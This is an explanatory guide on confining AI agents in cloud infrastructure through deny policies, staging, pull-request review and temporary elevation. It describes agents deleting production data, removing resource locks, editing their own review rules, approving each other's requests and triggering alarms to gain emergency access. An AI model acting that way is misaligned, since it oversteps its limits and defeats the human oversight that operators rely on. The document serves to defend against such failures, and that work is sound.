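| Guardrail | What it limits | An important gap |
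|---|---|---|
| AWS service control policy | Identities in member accounts | Outsiders with access to a resource |
| AWS resource control policy | Resources in member accounts | Services without support, such as RDS |
| AWS permissions boundary | One user or role | Every other identity in the account |
| Azure Policy denyAction | Deletion of resources | Everything except deletion |
| Azure resource lock | Changes to resources, or only their deletion | Data inside the resource |
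| Google Cloud deny policy | Identities' use of certain permissions | Permissions that Google doesn't let customers deny |
| Google Cloud principal access boundary | Resources that identities can reach | Permissions that the boundary's version can't block |
| Google Cloud organization policy | Configuration of resources | Most existing violations |

### How AWS combines allows and denies

Several policies may apply to one request, and they may disagree. AWS (2025) documents the order in which it evaluates them when the identity and the resource are in the same account:

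1. AWS looks for an explicit denial of the action in every policy that applies. If it finds one, it refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow.
2. AWS checks that the organization's RCPs allow the action, and then that its SCPs do.
3. AWS looks for a policy that grants the action, attached either to the identity or, for most resources, to the resource.
4. If the identity has a permissions boundary, the boundary must allow the action.
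5. If the identity is using a temporary session with its own session policy, that policy must allow the action too.

AWS refuses any action that no policy allows. For a role that gets its permissions from its own policy, the allowed actions are (R ∩ O ∩ I ∩ B ∩ S) − D. R, O, I, B and S are the sets of actions allowed by the RCPs, the SCPs, the identity's policy, the boundary and the session policy, and D is the set of actions that any of them explicitly denies. The formula leaves out the set for any policy type that the request doesn't have.

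The theatre's administrator role allows every action, and so does the default SCP that AWS attaches to each account. If the theatre adds an SCP that denies deleting a database, D contains that one action and the role can still do everything else. The agent can't get around the denial by granting itself more permissions, because a larger I doesn't make D smaller.

Leaving an action out of a policy is weaker than denying it. In AWS's example, a user's boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, yet he can read a secret because the policy on the secret names him directly. An explicit denial in his boundary would have stopped him. A team that wants to forbid an agent an action should therefore deny it explicitly, even if the agent's current policies don't grant it.

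### One administrator role, three deletions

Suppose an agent has the administrator role in the theatre's production account, and the theatre has attached the SCP that forbids deleting RDS databases. The theatre also keeps its newsletter archive on a volume at Railway, and the agent has found a token for it.

The agent first asks AWS to delete the database that holds the ticket orders. AWS refuses because the request goes to its control plane, where the SCP applies. AWS would also refuse the request if it came from the web console or Terraform, because both use the same operation. RDS has separate operations for deleting clusters, snapshots and retained backups, so the SCP has to list those as well.

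Next, the agent connects to the database and sends an SQL command to drop the orders table. The database checks whether the agent's login may drop the table, and AWS's policies don't affect that check. The agent may not need to find a password, because it can use an administrator role to read one from Secrets Manager or reset the database's master password. The theatre could deny those actions too, with an exception for the application, which has to read its own password. But an agent that already has the password can use it without permission from AWS.

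Finally, the agent uses the token to ask Railway to delete the volume. The request never reaches AWS, so only Railway's permissions can stop it.

| Attempted deletion | Does the SCP stop it? | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The RDS database, through AWS | Yes | The SCP |
| The orders table, through SQL | No | A database login without permission to drop tables |
| The volume at Railway | No | A Railway token that doesn't cover the volume |

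An AWS denial like this one could have prevented only the DataTalks.Club deletion among the four described earlier, because there Terraform sent AWS a request to delete the database. The other three agents used database commands or another provider's API. Even at DataTalks.Club, the denial would have applied only if the account had belonged to an organization, and Terraform could still have deleted the network and load balancers unless the policy covered them.

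Azure's guardrails have the same weakness. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* explains that a read-only lock on a database server still lets users delete the data in its databases. Similarly, a lock on a storage account blocks an agent from deleting a file share through the control plane, but an equivalent request through the data plane succeeds.

### Conditions that single out agents

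The theatre may want to let its engineers, but not its agents, delete databases. AWS runs its own MCP servers, through which an agent can call more than 15,000 AWS operations using the credentials of the person who set it up. AWS marks each request that comes through these servers with aws:ViaAWSMCPService, a condition key, which is a labelled value that policies can check. An SCP can use this key to deny an action only when the request comes through one of these servers. A second key identifies which server the agent used.

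With such an SCP, the theatre's agent can't delete a database through AWS's MCP server, while an engineer with the same role still can from the web console. But the agent can still delete the database with AWS's command-line tool, because the key is missing from that request and the denial doesn't apply. An agent that gets an error from the MCP server may well try the command line next.

The theatre can close this gap by reversing the condition on a role that only the agent uses, so that AWS denies every request that doesn't come through its MCP server. This also blocks the command-line tool, because AWS treats a request without the key as coming from somewhere else. One of AWS's own examples uses this form to allow operations on its Kubernetes service only through that service's MCP server. The theatre can't reverse the condition on a role that its engineers share, because that would block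 their ordinary work.

MCP servers that a team runs itself don't add AWS's keys. AWS suggests modifying such a server to attach a session tag, a label on its temporary credentials that policies can check. The tag restricts the agent only while it uses those credentials.

Teams could once block AWS's MCP server by denying special permissions such as aws-mcp:InvokeMcp. AWS now says that these denials have no effect and that customers must use the condition keys instead. A team that hasn't updated its policies may wrongly believe it has blocked agents.

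An agent that calls one of Google Cloud's MCP servers needs one permission to use the server's tools and another for the underlying action. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, an organization can similarly deny the first permission for every tool not marked as read-only. This doesn't affect Google's Resource Manager server, MCP servers from other companies, or agents that call Google Cloud directly.

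A denial tied to the agent's own identity would be harder to avoid than one tied to its route. AWS previewed separate identities for agents in early December 2026, along with Greenlight, a service that checks agents against rules, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. But an agent that uses an engineer's key would still be identified as the engineer. Denying everyone is therefore safer for actions that almost nobody needs to take, such as deleting the production database.

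### Who is exempt

SCPs and RCPs don't apply to an organization's management account, which is the account that created it. The theatre would therefore gain no protection by creating an organization from its production account. It can instead open an empty account, create the organization there and invite the production account to join. No agent should have credentials for the management account, because someone with enough access there can switch SCPs off. Doing so detaches them all, and switching SCPs back on does not reattach them.

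AWS also exempts service-linked roles, which its own services use to work in customers' accounts.

On Azure, anyone with the Owner role on a resource can remove its lock, so an agent with that role needs two commands to delete the resource instead of one. The lock would still stop an accidental deletion, but an agent that reads the error may remove the lock to finish its task. A denyAction policy can't prevent this, because Microsoft exempts locks from it so that administrators can't lock themselves out.

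A denyAction policy also doesn't protect a resource if someone deletes the resource that contains it or the whole subscription. Azure SQL databases, for example, belong to a server, so the policy has to cover the server as well as the databases.

### The cost of a denial, and how to test one

A guardrail can also stop engineers from fixing an outage. On Azure, a read-only lock on a resource group prevents everyone from restarting the virtual machines in it, and it can prevent a team from adding capacity to a web application. Microsoft warns that even a lock against deletion makes virtual machine backups fail if someone puts it on the resource group that Azure's backup service creates, because the service keeps at most 18 restore points and has to delete old ones to make room.

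The theatre can avoid most of this by denying only a few actions that are destructive and rarely urgent. Banning the deletion of databases wouldn't delay a recovery, because restoring an RDS backup creates a new database next to the old one. But it would be a mistake to ban modifying them, since engineers might need to enlarge a database when a popular show goes on sale. In case someone has to delete a database quickly, the theatre can exempt an emergency role that no agent can use.

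AWS strongly advises against attaching an SCP to a whole organization without testing it. It suggests creating an organizational unit for the new policy and moving accounts into it one or a few at a time. AWS activity logs show which operations an account has used, but a check of the past month would miss a job that runs once a year. Google Cloud offers a dry-run mode for organization policies, which records violations without blocking them. According to Native, a team using Azure can apply a new policy to a few locations or types of resource first.

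At the theatre, an engineer might test the ban on deleting databases like this:

1. Search the logs for programs that delete databases, such as a nightly job that removes temporary copies.
2. Attach the SCP to the staging account and try to delete a scrap database there with full administrator rights. AWS should refuse.
3. Check that engineers can still restart, enlarge and restore a database, and that the nightly job still works or has an exception.
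4. Attach the SCP to the production account and repeat the attempt on an empty database created for the test. If the policy contains a mistake, the attempt will succeed, so nobody should test it on the real orders.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the policy or the organization, from every route an agent could use.

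## Can agents be confined to staging and pull requests?

A ban on deleting databases still lets the theatre's agent make many other damaging changes to production. The theatre can prevent most of them by giving the agent write access only to staging and requiring it to submit production changes as pull requests that someone else merges. The agent can then experiment on invented orders, and its mistakes reach customers only if they get past the checks between staging and production.

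### What separates staging from production

Abdelwahab writes that an action in one Railway environment can't affect another, but that separation didn't restrict PocketOS's agent, whose token covered the whole account.

A separate cloud account is a stronger boundary, because a role in one account has no power in another unless somebody grants it. HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, recommends giving each Terraform project its own cloud sub-account, so that an agent limited to one project can't build anything in another's. Separate networks add a second barrier. If staging has no route to the production database, an agent there can't use a production password it finds. Network separation would not have helped PocketOS unless it also blocked Railway's public API, which the agent probably needed for its work in staging.

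Production credentials also have to stay off every machine and out of every repository where the agent works. Staging needs its own database, as the Replit simulation showed.

Shared configuration can reconnect staging to production without anyone noticing. For example, the ticket shop might read its database address from a setting and fall back to the production address if the setting is missing. If an agent tidying up staging removes the setting and the application restarts, the next test writes to the live orders. It would be safer if the application refused to start without the setting. Outside services need the same care, because an agent that tests refunds with the live payment key can refund real customers.

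### Database branches, previews and what they miss

When several agents share one staging system, one agent's half-finished change can break another's test. A preview environment avoids this by giving each pull request its own temporary copy of the application. A database branch does the same for data. Some hosts create a branch almost instantly by sharing the original's stored data and recording only the differences, so an agent can drop a table on its branch without affecting the original.

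A branch of the production database contains real customers' names and addresses, so the theatre should branch from a copy without them. The agent should get a login only for its own branch. The pipeline that creates the branches should hold the host's management key, which may also be able to delete the original.

Some faults appear only in production. Indexing 500 test orders is instant, but indexing five million real ones can take minutes, and by default PostgreSQL blocks new orders until it is done. Real data also contains values that nobody thought to put in the test data, like the one that caused Zenchef's fault. Microsoft (2026) warns that if a team's pipelines don't run consistently across environments, agents will produce code that passes locally and fails in production.

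A full-size branch would expose the slow index but not how checkout behaves when a popular show goes on sale and thousands of people try to buy at once, so the theatre still needs to release changes gradually.

### One change, from the agent's branch to the cluster

GitOps means operating a system by changing files in a repository and having an automated controller apply the changes. Argo CD and Flux are open-source controllers that do this for Kubernetes. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* points out that a deployment pipeline only has to write to the repository and needs no direct access to Argo CD.

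Suppose the theatre runs the ticket shop this way, and an agent decides that checkout is slow because two copies of the application can't keep up. It proposes four. With GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Argo CD, the change goes through these steps:

1. The agent edits one line of a settings file on its own branch. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, it can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/".
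2. A pipeline checks that the file is valid. This needs no access to the cluster. Flux, for example, publishes an audit tool for agents that works entirely on local files.
3. An engineer reviews the pull request. If the repository requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains, the approval of the person who asked for the change doesn't count, so a second person has to look at it.
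4. An engineer merges the change into the main branch. Branch protection, a set of rules on the repository, blocks the merge until the required checks and approvals are in place.
5. Argo CD compares the repository with the cluster, finds the difference and starts two more copies. By default, it checks every two to three minutes.

| Step | Identity that can write | What it can write |
|---|---|---|
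| Edit | The agent | Its own branch |
| Checks | The pipeline's temporary token | Test results |
| Review | An engineer who did not request the change | An approval |
| Merge | An engineer, within the branch protection rules | The main branch |
| Apply | Argo CD's account in the cluster | The ticket shop's resources |

Neither the agent nor the pipeline has credentials for the cluster. But anyone who can push or merge to the main branch can make Argo CD change production.

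A team can undo this arrangement by connecting the agent directly to the controller. The npm page for Argo CD's MCP server lists tools that create, update and delete applications, and Glama's *argocd-mcp* page shows that the server's read-only mode is off by default. The Flux MCP server has the same default, according to Flux Operator's *Flux MCP Server Configuration*, and the sample installation inside a cluster gives it full administrator rights. Flux Operator recommends read-only mode for production. ControlPlane offers a version of the Flux server that can't change the cluster, even if its credentials would allow it.

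Previewing a change can also require permission to make it. Flux Operator's read-only mode includes a tool that compares a proposed file with the live cluster. But Kubernetes requires the same permission for this trial run as for the real change, so an account that can only view objects gets an error. The theatre could let the agent run the comparison against a staging cluster, or have a separate server run it with credentials the agent can't read.

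### Planning and applying in Terraform

Terraform permissions are easier to divide, because making a plan requires only read access. A reader of Alexey Grigorev's write-up of the DataTalks.Club deletion suggested giving the agent credentials that let it inspect the cloud account and make a plan. A person would have to take on a second role to apply the plan, ideally with an extra login check or a time limit.

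Scalr, which sells a service for running Terraform, would also deny the agent permission to write to the state file, because a wrong entry there could later lead a trusted role to delete the wrong resources.

In HashiCorp's design for HCP Terraform, its hosted service, the agent commits to a feature branch and holds a token for one project, but no cloud keys. Merging to a protected branch starts a run, which makes a plan, estimates its cost, checks it against the customer's policies and applies it once a person has approved. The run gets short-lived cloud credentials, which HCP Terraform revokes when the run ends. A plan that breaks a mandatory policy stops the run, while one that breaks only an advisory policy produces a warning. HashiCorp has an interest in promoting this design and gives no figures on how often it has stopped an agent's mistake.

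Agents can also start runs through HashiCorp's MCP server. By default, an agent can start a run that only plans, or one that applies the plan if somebody approves it, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server reference*. If a team sets ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS to true, the agent can also approve runs and create ones that destroy infrastructure. Mikhalev (2026), in *Terraform MCP server GA*, tested the server and found nothing wrong with the code the agent generated, but still advises teams to leave the setting off until they have policies in place and a record of who approved each run.

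Leaving the setting off restricts an agent less than it appears to. Terraform divides infrastructure into workspaces, and a team can turn on auto-apply for a workspace. HashiCorp's *Run Modes and Options* explains that Terraform then applies a successful plan immediately. If the agent's token permits applying, an ordinary run could therefore change production without anyone's approval. The reference also lists tools that change a workspace's configuration, add people to teams and grant teams access, and none of these tools requires the setting to be on.

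The user's token is the firmer limit. HashiCorp's *Security model for Terraform MCP server* states that the hosted version of the server can't do anything the token doesn't allow. The theatre should give its agent a token that can create plans but not apply them or manage teams, and keep auto-apply off in production.

### What the reviewer should see

A small edit can destroy a database, so the reviewer needs to see the plan as well as the edit. Suppose the theatre asks its agent to encrypt the orders database. The agent changes one word in the Terraform description, from "false" to "true", which looks like a security improvement. But AWS can't turn on encryption for an existing RDS database, so Terraform would delete the database and create an empty one in its place. The plan, shortened here, makes this clear:

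```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol "-/+" means Terraform will destroy the resource and then recreate it. A reviewer who sees it can reject the change and ask for a safer method, such as making an encrypted copy from a snapshot and switching the application over to it.

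Reviewers can easily miss deletions in a plan with a hundred changes. The pipeline should put them at the top of the pull request, with the cloud account, the database's identifier, the setting that would cause the deletion and the time of the last backup. The identifier matters because a reviewer may approve a sensible command without realizing which resources it covers, as Grigorev did. A mandatory policy can also stop any run that would delete a production database.

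The reviewer has to approve the exact plan that Terraform will apply. If someone changes the infrastructure between the review and the merge, the run after the merge may produce a different plan. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made, but a pipeline that makes a new plan after the merge needs another approval.

### Ways around the review

Requiring approval for a change protects little if an agent can give that approval. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops users from having an automated workflow approve their changes, but it left such approvals allowed by default to avoid disrupting existing workflows.

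GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval towards the number of approvals a pull request needs. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's full review to pull requests written by Copilot's own cloud agent. GitHub (2026) also released a preview of Agent Merge, which resolves review comments, failed checks and conflicts. If a team turns on all three, an engineer may have little left to do except merge.

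GitHub's *Application card* advises teams to add careful human review, because Copilot can miss problems, especially in large or complex changes. Administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve, and they should exclude infrastructure, workflows and database changes. No agent should have permission to merge into the main branch. Branch protection has to cover administrators as well, or an agent on an administrator's laptop could use the administrator's login to bypass it.

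Automated checks can also give an agent access to production, because they usually run its code before anyone has read it. If the pipeline holds a production key, the agent's code can read that key. By default, GitHub doesn't run workflows on Copilot's changes until a person presses a button, and it tells that person to look closely at edits to the workflow files. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this step to get test results sooner, despite the risk to secrets.

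Inspecting the workflow files isn't enough, because an unchanged workflow will run a new test, and that test can read any secret available to the workflow. A Terraform plan carries a similar risk, because a description can make Terraform run another program during planning. The theatre should keep production secrets out of checks on unmerged code and release them only to workflows on the main branch. It can then skip the button for ordinary tests at little risk. Plans against production do need credentials, so an engineer should read the edit before the plan runs, and the planning role should be read-only.

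An agent may also be able to edit the rules that apply to its own work. Copilot's reviewer follows instructions stored in the repository, and GitHub says it reads them from the branch under review. This lets a team test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an agent loosen the instructions in the same pull request as the code being reviewed. Similarly, Terraform's prevent_destroy setting rejects any plan to delete a particular resource, but the setting is part of that resource's configuration, so an agent that removes the configuration also removes the protection.

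Even a policy outside the repository may depend on something the agent can change. Mikhalev suggests a policy that blocks an apply unless the workspace has a tag showing that someone has recorded an approver. But the MCP server has a tool for adding tags to workspaces, so an agent with a broad enough token could add that tag itself. The theatre should store binding policies where the agent has no write access and require a named engineer to approve any change to workflow files or review instructions. HashiCorp says an agent on HCP Terraform can't bypass a mandatory policy unless it has permission to manage or override policies.

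Finally, a controller applies bad changes as well as good ones. If the agent writes zero copies instead of four and the reviewer misses it, Argo CD will take the ticket shop offline within minutes. Argo CD has some protection against deletions. By default, it leaves a resource running after its file is removed from the repository. Even if a team turns on automatic deletion, Argo CD won't delete everything in an application unless the team allows that too.

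Argo CD's *Sync Options* describes another setting, which makes Argo CD wait for manual confirmation before deleting a chosen resource. The agent must not have the access needed to give that confirmation. A resource's own setting also overrides the one for the whole application, so reviewers should watch for pull requests that change settings on individual resources. None of this would stop the change to zero copies. To prevent that, the theatre needs an automated check that rejects fewer than two copies, and it needs to test each change in staging before production.

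### The delay during an outage

All these steps take time, which matters most when the ticket shop is down. Suppose the checks take six minutes, an engineer takes five to review the change, Argo CD takes up to three to notice it and the new copies take two to start. The repair could take 16 minutes, more than a third of the theatre's monthly error budget. At 3 a.m., finding a second engineer could take longer than all the other steps combined.

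Argo CD can also get in the way of a quick manual repair. It can't roll back an application while automatic syncing is on, so engineers must either turn syncing off or reverse the change in the repository. If a team turns on self-healing, Argo CD reverses any change made directly to the cluster, by default after about five seconds, so a repair may work briefly and then be undone without the engineer knowing why.

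The theatre can shorten the wait by having GitHub notify Argo CD as soon as someone merges a change. It can also run fewer checks when an engineer restores a version that has already passed review. But if the theatre is losing sales every minute, an engineer should turn off automatic syncing and make the repair directly. Meanwhile, the agent can prepare a pull request with the same change. An engineer should merge it before turning syncing back on, or Argo CD may undo the repair.

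## How can an agent get more access for a short time?

Some repairs don't change any file, so an agent can't submit them as a pull request. If one of the theatre's two servers runs out of memory, for example, it may only need a restart. The theatre could give its agent permanent permission to restart servers, but the agent would then have that permission in every investigation, including those where it misreads a log.

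With just-in-time elevation, an agent requests extra permissions for a stated task. A person usually approves or refuses the request, and any permissions granted expire after a set time. Break-glass access is for emergencies. It skips the approval and raises an alert, and somebody later reviews what happened.

### One elevation, step by step

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a service that adds and removes temporary permissions. An administrator first creates an entitlement, a rule that says who may request which roles, for how long and with whose approval. If the theatre ran its shop on Google Cloud, a restart could go like this:

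1. The agent requests the restart role for 30 minutes and gives a reason, such as "Server 2 has used 97% of its memory since 14:10".
2. It limits the request to server 2. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* says this option is in preview and needs a higher tier of Google's security product. Without it, the administrator can write the limit into the entitlement.
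3. An engineer approves or denies the request. Nobody can approve their own, and a request that nobody answers expires after 24 hours.
4. Google Cloud attaches the role to the agent's identity.
5. The agent restarts the server and gives up the role. If it forgets, Google Cloud removes the role when the time runs out.
6. An engineer compares the record of the grant with the commands the agent ran.

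The engineer in step 3 should check that the problem still exists. In a sample record in Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*, the approver refuses because the outage is already over. The agent's stated reason is weak evidence, since a language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong diagnosis. Parkinson and colleagues propose building the explanation from facts that the issuing system holds, such as the task and the permissions requested, because a prompt injection could control what the agent writes.

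In step 4, the role goes to the identity, so every session that shares the identity can use it. Teleport, a tool that manages access to servers and databases, instead ties the extra access to a new login. In an example from Teleport's *Role Access Requests*, a contractor requests a database role, a reviewer approves it, and the contractor logs in again with the request's number to get that role alongside the usual ones. The role lasts an hour but opens every database, so copying the example would give brief access with a very large blast radius.

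Surapani and colleagues also propose giving an agent one credential that proves its identity and another that lets it act. The system would issue the second only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call.

An expiry time does not help if the agent uses its temporary role to give itself permanent permissions. For this reason, Teleport warns reviewers about roles that can edit other roles.

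### Azure SRE Agent at night

Azure SRE Agent can ask to use an administrator's credentials when its own identity lacks a permission. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, if an agent with only Reader access tries to restart a web application, it reports the authorization error and shows a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action" button. If an administrator presses it, the agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials, and the result names that person.

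The request names the Azure interface the agent would use. One of Microsoft's examples is the general interface for managing Azure resources, where an administrator may have far more rights than a restart requires. The agent still refuses to run deletion commands or any command for Azure's password store.

Microsoft's documents differ on whether its agent keeps the administrator's permissions after the operation. One says that it does not. But *Agent Permissions* says that the system stores an encrypted token with the approval and, in a deep investigation, reuses it for every operation in that task. An administrator who presses the button during a deep investigation should assume that the agent can also use the token for later commands in that task.

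Microsoft illustrates the agent's work with an alert at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds memory at 94%, recalls that a restart solved the problem before, and proposes another. Microsoft says the agent handles everything "while you sleep", but in the default Review mode the restart waits until somebody approves it. Autonomous mode removes that wait only if the agent already has the permission, as Microsoft's table of run modes shows:

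| Can the agent's own identity restart the application? | Mode | What happens if nobody is awake |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Review | The restart waits for approval |
| Yes | Autonomous | The agent restarts the application |
| No | Review | The restart waits for approval and for an administrator's credentials |
| No | Autonomous | The restart waits for an administrator's credentials |

If the theatre's checkout failed at 3:47 a.m. and nobody responded until 8, the outage would last 253 minutes and use almost six months of error budget. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises teams to set a time limit on each request, pass it to a second reviewer if the first doesn't answer, and normally block the action if nobody does. According to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, only an administrator can approve Azure SRE Agent's actions. The buttons are disabled for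 an engineer with only the standard role, so the person on call needs to be an administrator.

### Should agents have break-glass access?

Companies differ on what counts as an emergency. AWS's *Break glass access* gives examples such as a failed login system or the loss of an entire cloud team, and recommends an alarm whenever anyone uses emergency access. Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)* is more permissive, giving staff full access without approval during on-call hours, though they need a colleague or manager to sign off during business hours.

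Google Cloud suggests letting agents temporarily elevate their own access for automated tasks instead of giving them permanent roles. An administrator can turn off approval for an entitlement by choosing "Activate access without approvals", according to Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager*. Temporary elevation shortens the time an agent holds a permission and leaves a record, but it doesn't stop a mistaken agent, which can request the role as easily as a correct one.

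There is a good case for barring agents from break-glass access. The agent would have to decide whether there was an emergency, partly from logs that strangers can write to. Break-glass access also relies on people being careful because they know their actions will be reviewed, and, as Parkinson and colleagues point out, an agent does not fear an audit. With full access, it could do what PocketOS's agent did in nine seconds, hours before anyone looked at the alert. The software vendor hoop.dev, in *Secure, Automated Break-Glass Access for Non-Human Identities*, accepts that a program may receive emergency access but says that a human must always approve it.

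A person can make that decision in advance. AWS describes grants in which a reviewer approves a kind of operation once, and the agent can then carry out later operations of that kind without asking. It says each grant should cover a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and nobody should approve every future operation of a given type. It also recommends excluding higher-risk operations or reconfirming them regularly. AWS presents these grants as a convenience for routine work, but they are also useful when nobody answers at night. An unnecessary restart makes a few of the theatre's orders fail, while waiting until morning could cost it a night's sales.

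The theatre can therefore keep its break-glass role for engineers and prepare a narrow grant for the agent. The grant might let the agent restart server 2 once, but only if server 1 is healthy and an outside monitor reports that checkout is failing. Engineers should also be able to use their emergency access when the agent is down. AWS warns against storing emergency procedures in systems that depend on the agent.

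If an alarm unlocks emergency access for an agent, the agent must not be able to change the monitor that raises the alarm. Azure SRE Agent can update monitoring settings even at its Reader level. If a similar agent could lower the alarm's threshold, it could set off the alarm and unlock its own emergency access.

### Power over another identity's access

An agent can also control access that it doesn't have itself. Suppose the theatre has a review agent that can read logs and approve a backup agent's requests for elevation. With approval, the backup agent can delete old backups. The review agent has no permission to delete anything, but if it can also add jobs to the backup agent's job list, it can order a deletion and then approve it.

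Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege misses this kind of power because it considers each identity's permissions separately. Parisel defines an agent's effective autonomy as its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. If A(V) is the set of actions assigned to agent V, the effective autonomy of agent U is

E(U) = ⋃ A(V), taken over U itself and every agent V that U can influence.

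For the review agent, E(U) includes deleting backups. The backup agent can also influence the review agent by giving a misleading reason for its request, which can lead the review agent to approve it. Parisel calls this decision manipulation. Google Cloud's ban on approving one's own request would not prevent either case, because the two agents have different identities.

The theatre could create this arrangement with ordinary settings. Google Cloud lets administrators make agents approvers, for instance to check a request against a support ticket. This check adds little protection if the requesting agent can open the ticket itself. AWS advises basing the final decision about an operation's risk on fixed rules, because text that misleads the requesting agent could also mislead a model assessing the request. Still, AWS expects that specialized agents might eventually replace some of the fixed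 limits on other agents.

Approval rights also make an account worth attacking. Teleport's *Just-in-Time Access Requests* says that approvers can have limited access themselves, so that they are not high-value targets. This limits what an attacker can do directly with an approver's stolen account, but an attacker who also controls a requester can give that requester any access the approver may grant.

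Parisel finds such links by drawing an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if they can exchange messages. The link must also score above a threshold the company sets. A link scores higher when the agents' resources are more sensitive and when the agents are further apart in the company's structure. The method deliberately overstates the danger, because it assumes influence over an agent could lead to any of that agent's actions.

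It can also leave out real links. In Parisel's invented example, an approver writes decisions that a requester in the same part of the company reads. The link scores about 0.014, below the threshold of about 0.219, so it gets no arrow. Parisel hasn't tested the method on a real company's agents. With only a few agents, the theatre can list which ones can approve, trigger or write instructions for another's elevation, and review every pair.

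### Why a time limit is not enough

Many temporary access periods suit the speed at which people work. GitLab's *Teleport Approver Workflow* gives staff renewable access for 12 hours, Microsoft's network agents can keep elevated permissions for up to eight hours, and Google Cloud allows temporary access for up to seven days. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends that agents' credentials last 15 to 60 minutes. An agent that makes one call every three seconds can make 600 calls in 30 minutes and 14,400 in 12 hours.

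Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a budget that runs down while it holds extra permissions. More powerful permissions use up the budget faster, and the agent loses all its extra access when the budget runs out. They illustrate this with a simulated coding agent that receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent obtains read access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget runs out. A separate rule against combining private data with public posting prevents the leak. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that authority whose misuse can't be undone should be forbidden or need approval for each use. They chose the numbers for illustration and have not tested the system.

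A limit on actions and targets suits the theatre's restart better. An agent allowed to restart server 2 once can't restart it again or take down both servers, however fast it works. Microsoft's single-use credential handles already work much like this.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a single-use approval that covers one exact change. The service checks the approval at the moment it makes the change, because an engineer may withdraw it while the agent is still preparing. In one experiment, three models fixed software and tried to publish it after the tester had revoked their approval. A service that checked only whether the resources had changed accepted all 12 production releases, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. Santos-Grueiro also found 17 security advisories for three agent products in which an approval either didn't cover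 what the agent did or remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. The check works only if every way of making the change goes through it.

Counting actions can still mislead, because one database command can delete every order. Agents can also stay within their own limits and do too much together. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents reacting to the same price alert. Each purchase passed its own checks, but the agents' combined exposure to losses averaged 2.4 times what the company would tolerate, and it reached 48 times with 1,000 agents. A shared budget that priced each purchase by its likely unrecoverable loss kept the total within the limit in all 300 runs, but it let through only 14% of the purchases in the rush. The result depends on pricing the losses correctly, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call the main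 unsolved problem.

The theatre needs one restart count shared by all its agents, but it doesn't need to put a value on each restart. Without a shared count, two agents that are each allowed one restart could take down both servers. Google Cloud's grants can limit roles, resources and time, but not the number of actions. The theatre could put the restart credential in a small program outside the agents' control. The program would accept only a server's name, check that the other server is healthy, and block a second restart until an engineer had looked at the first.

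## Who approves an agent's changes, and where do teams drop approval for speed?

The program that guards the theatre's restarts only has to check whether the other server is healthy. For most other changes, somebody has to judge whether the change makes sense. An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until an authorized person or check permits it, and teams place gates at different points in an agent's work:

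| What the approver decides on | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One command | Just before the agent runs it | An agent may ask hundreds of times a day |
| A plan | Once, before the agent starts | The agent may depart from the plan |
| A code change | Before someone merges it | Direct changes to production bypass it |
| A class of actions, such as restarts | Once, weeks or months ahead | Nobody looks at the individual case |

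People seem to think harder about plans than about commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests for permission. A user may reject a safe plan just to get a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many plans were dangerous.

### What Azure SRE Agent holds for approval

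Azure SRE Agent's Review mode requires an administrator's approval for only some of the agent's actions. Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains that the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting an application or running a Kubernetes command. The agent can still send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval. If the theatre connected its mailing list, the agent could tell 5,000 customers that tonight's show was cancelled without an administrator approving the message, even though it would need approval for a 30-second restart.

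Customers can close this gap with tool access policies or hooks. A policy sets individual tools to allow, ask or deny, and a hook runs a check before or after a tool call. A matching policy overrides the run mode, so a team should also look for "allow" rules that remove an approval step it relies on.

Microsoft has also changed the defaults. In an earlier version of its documentation, incident response plans started in Review mode and could not give an agent more autonomy than its global mode allowed, so an agent set globally to Review could not act alone on any incident. In the current version, plans start in Autonomous mode, and the global mode applies only where nobody has set a mode for the plan or task. Microsoft still recommends Review for production incidents, but customers have to change the default to get it. The restart at 3:47 a.m. would wait for approval only if someone had made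 that change.

### How often do people catch a bad request?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, by Anthropic's count. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. To measure how many dangerous requests people miss, a researcher has to plant some.

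Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command at a permission prompt. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced the real command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

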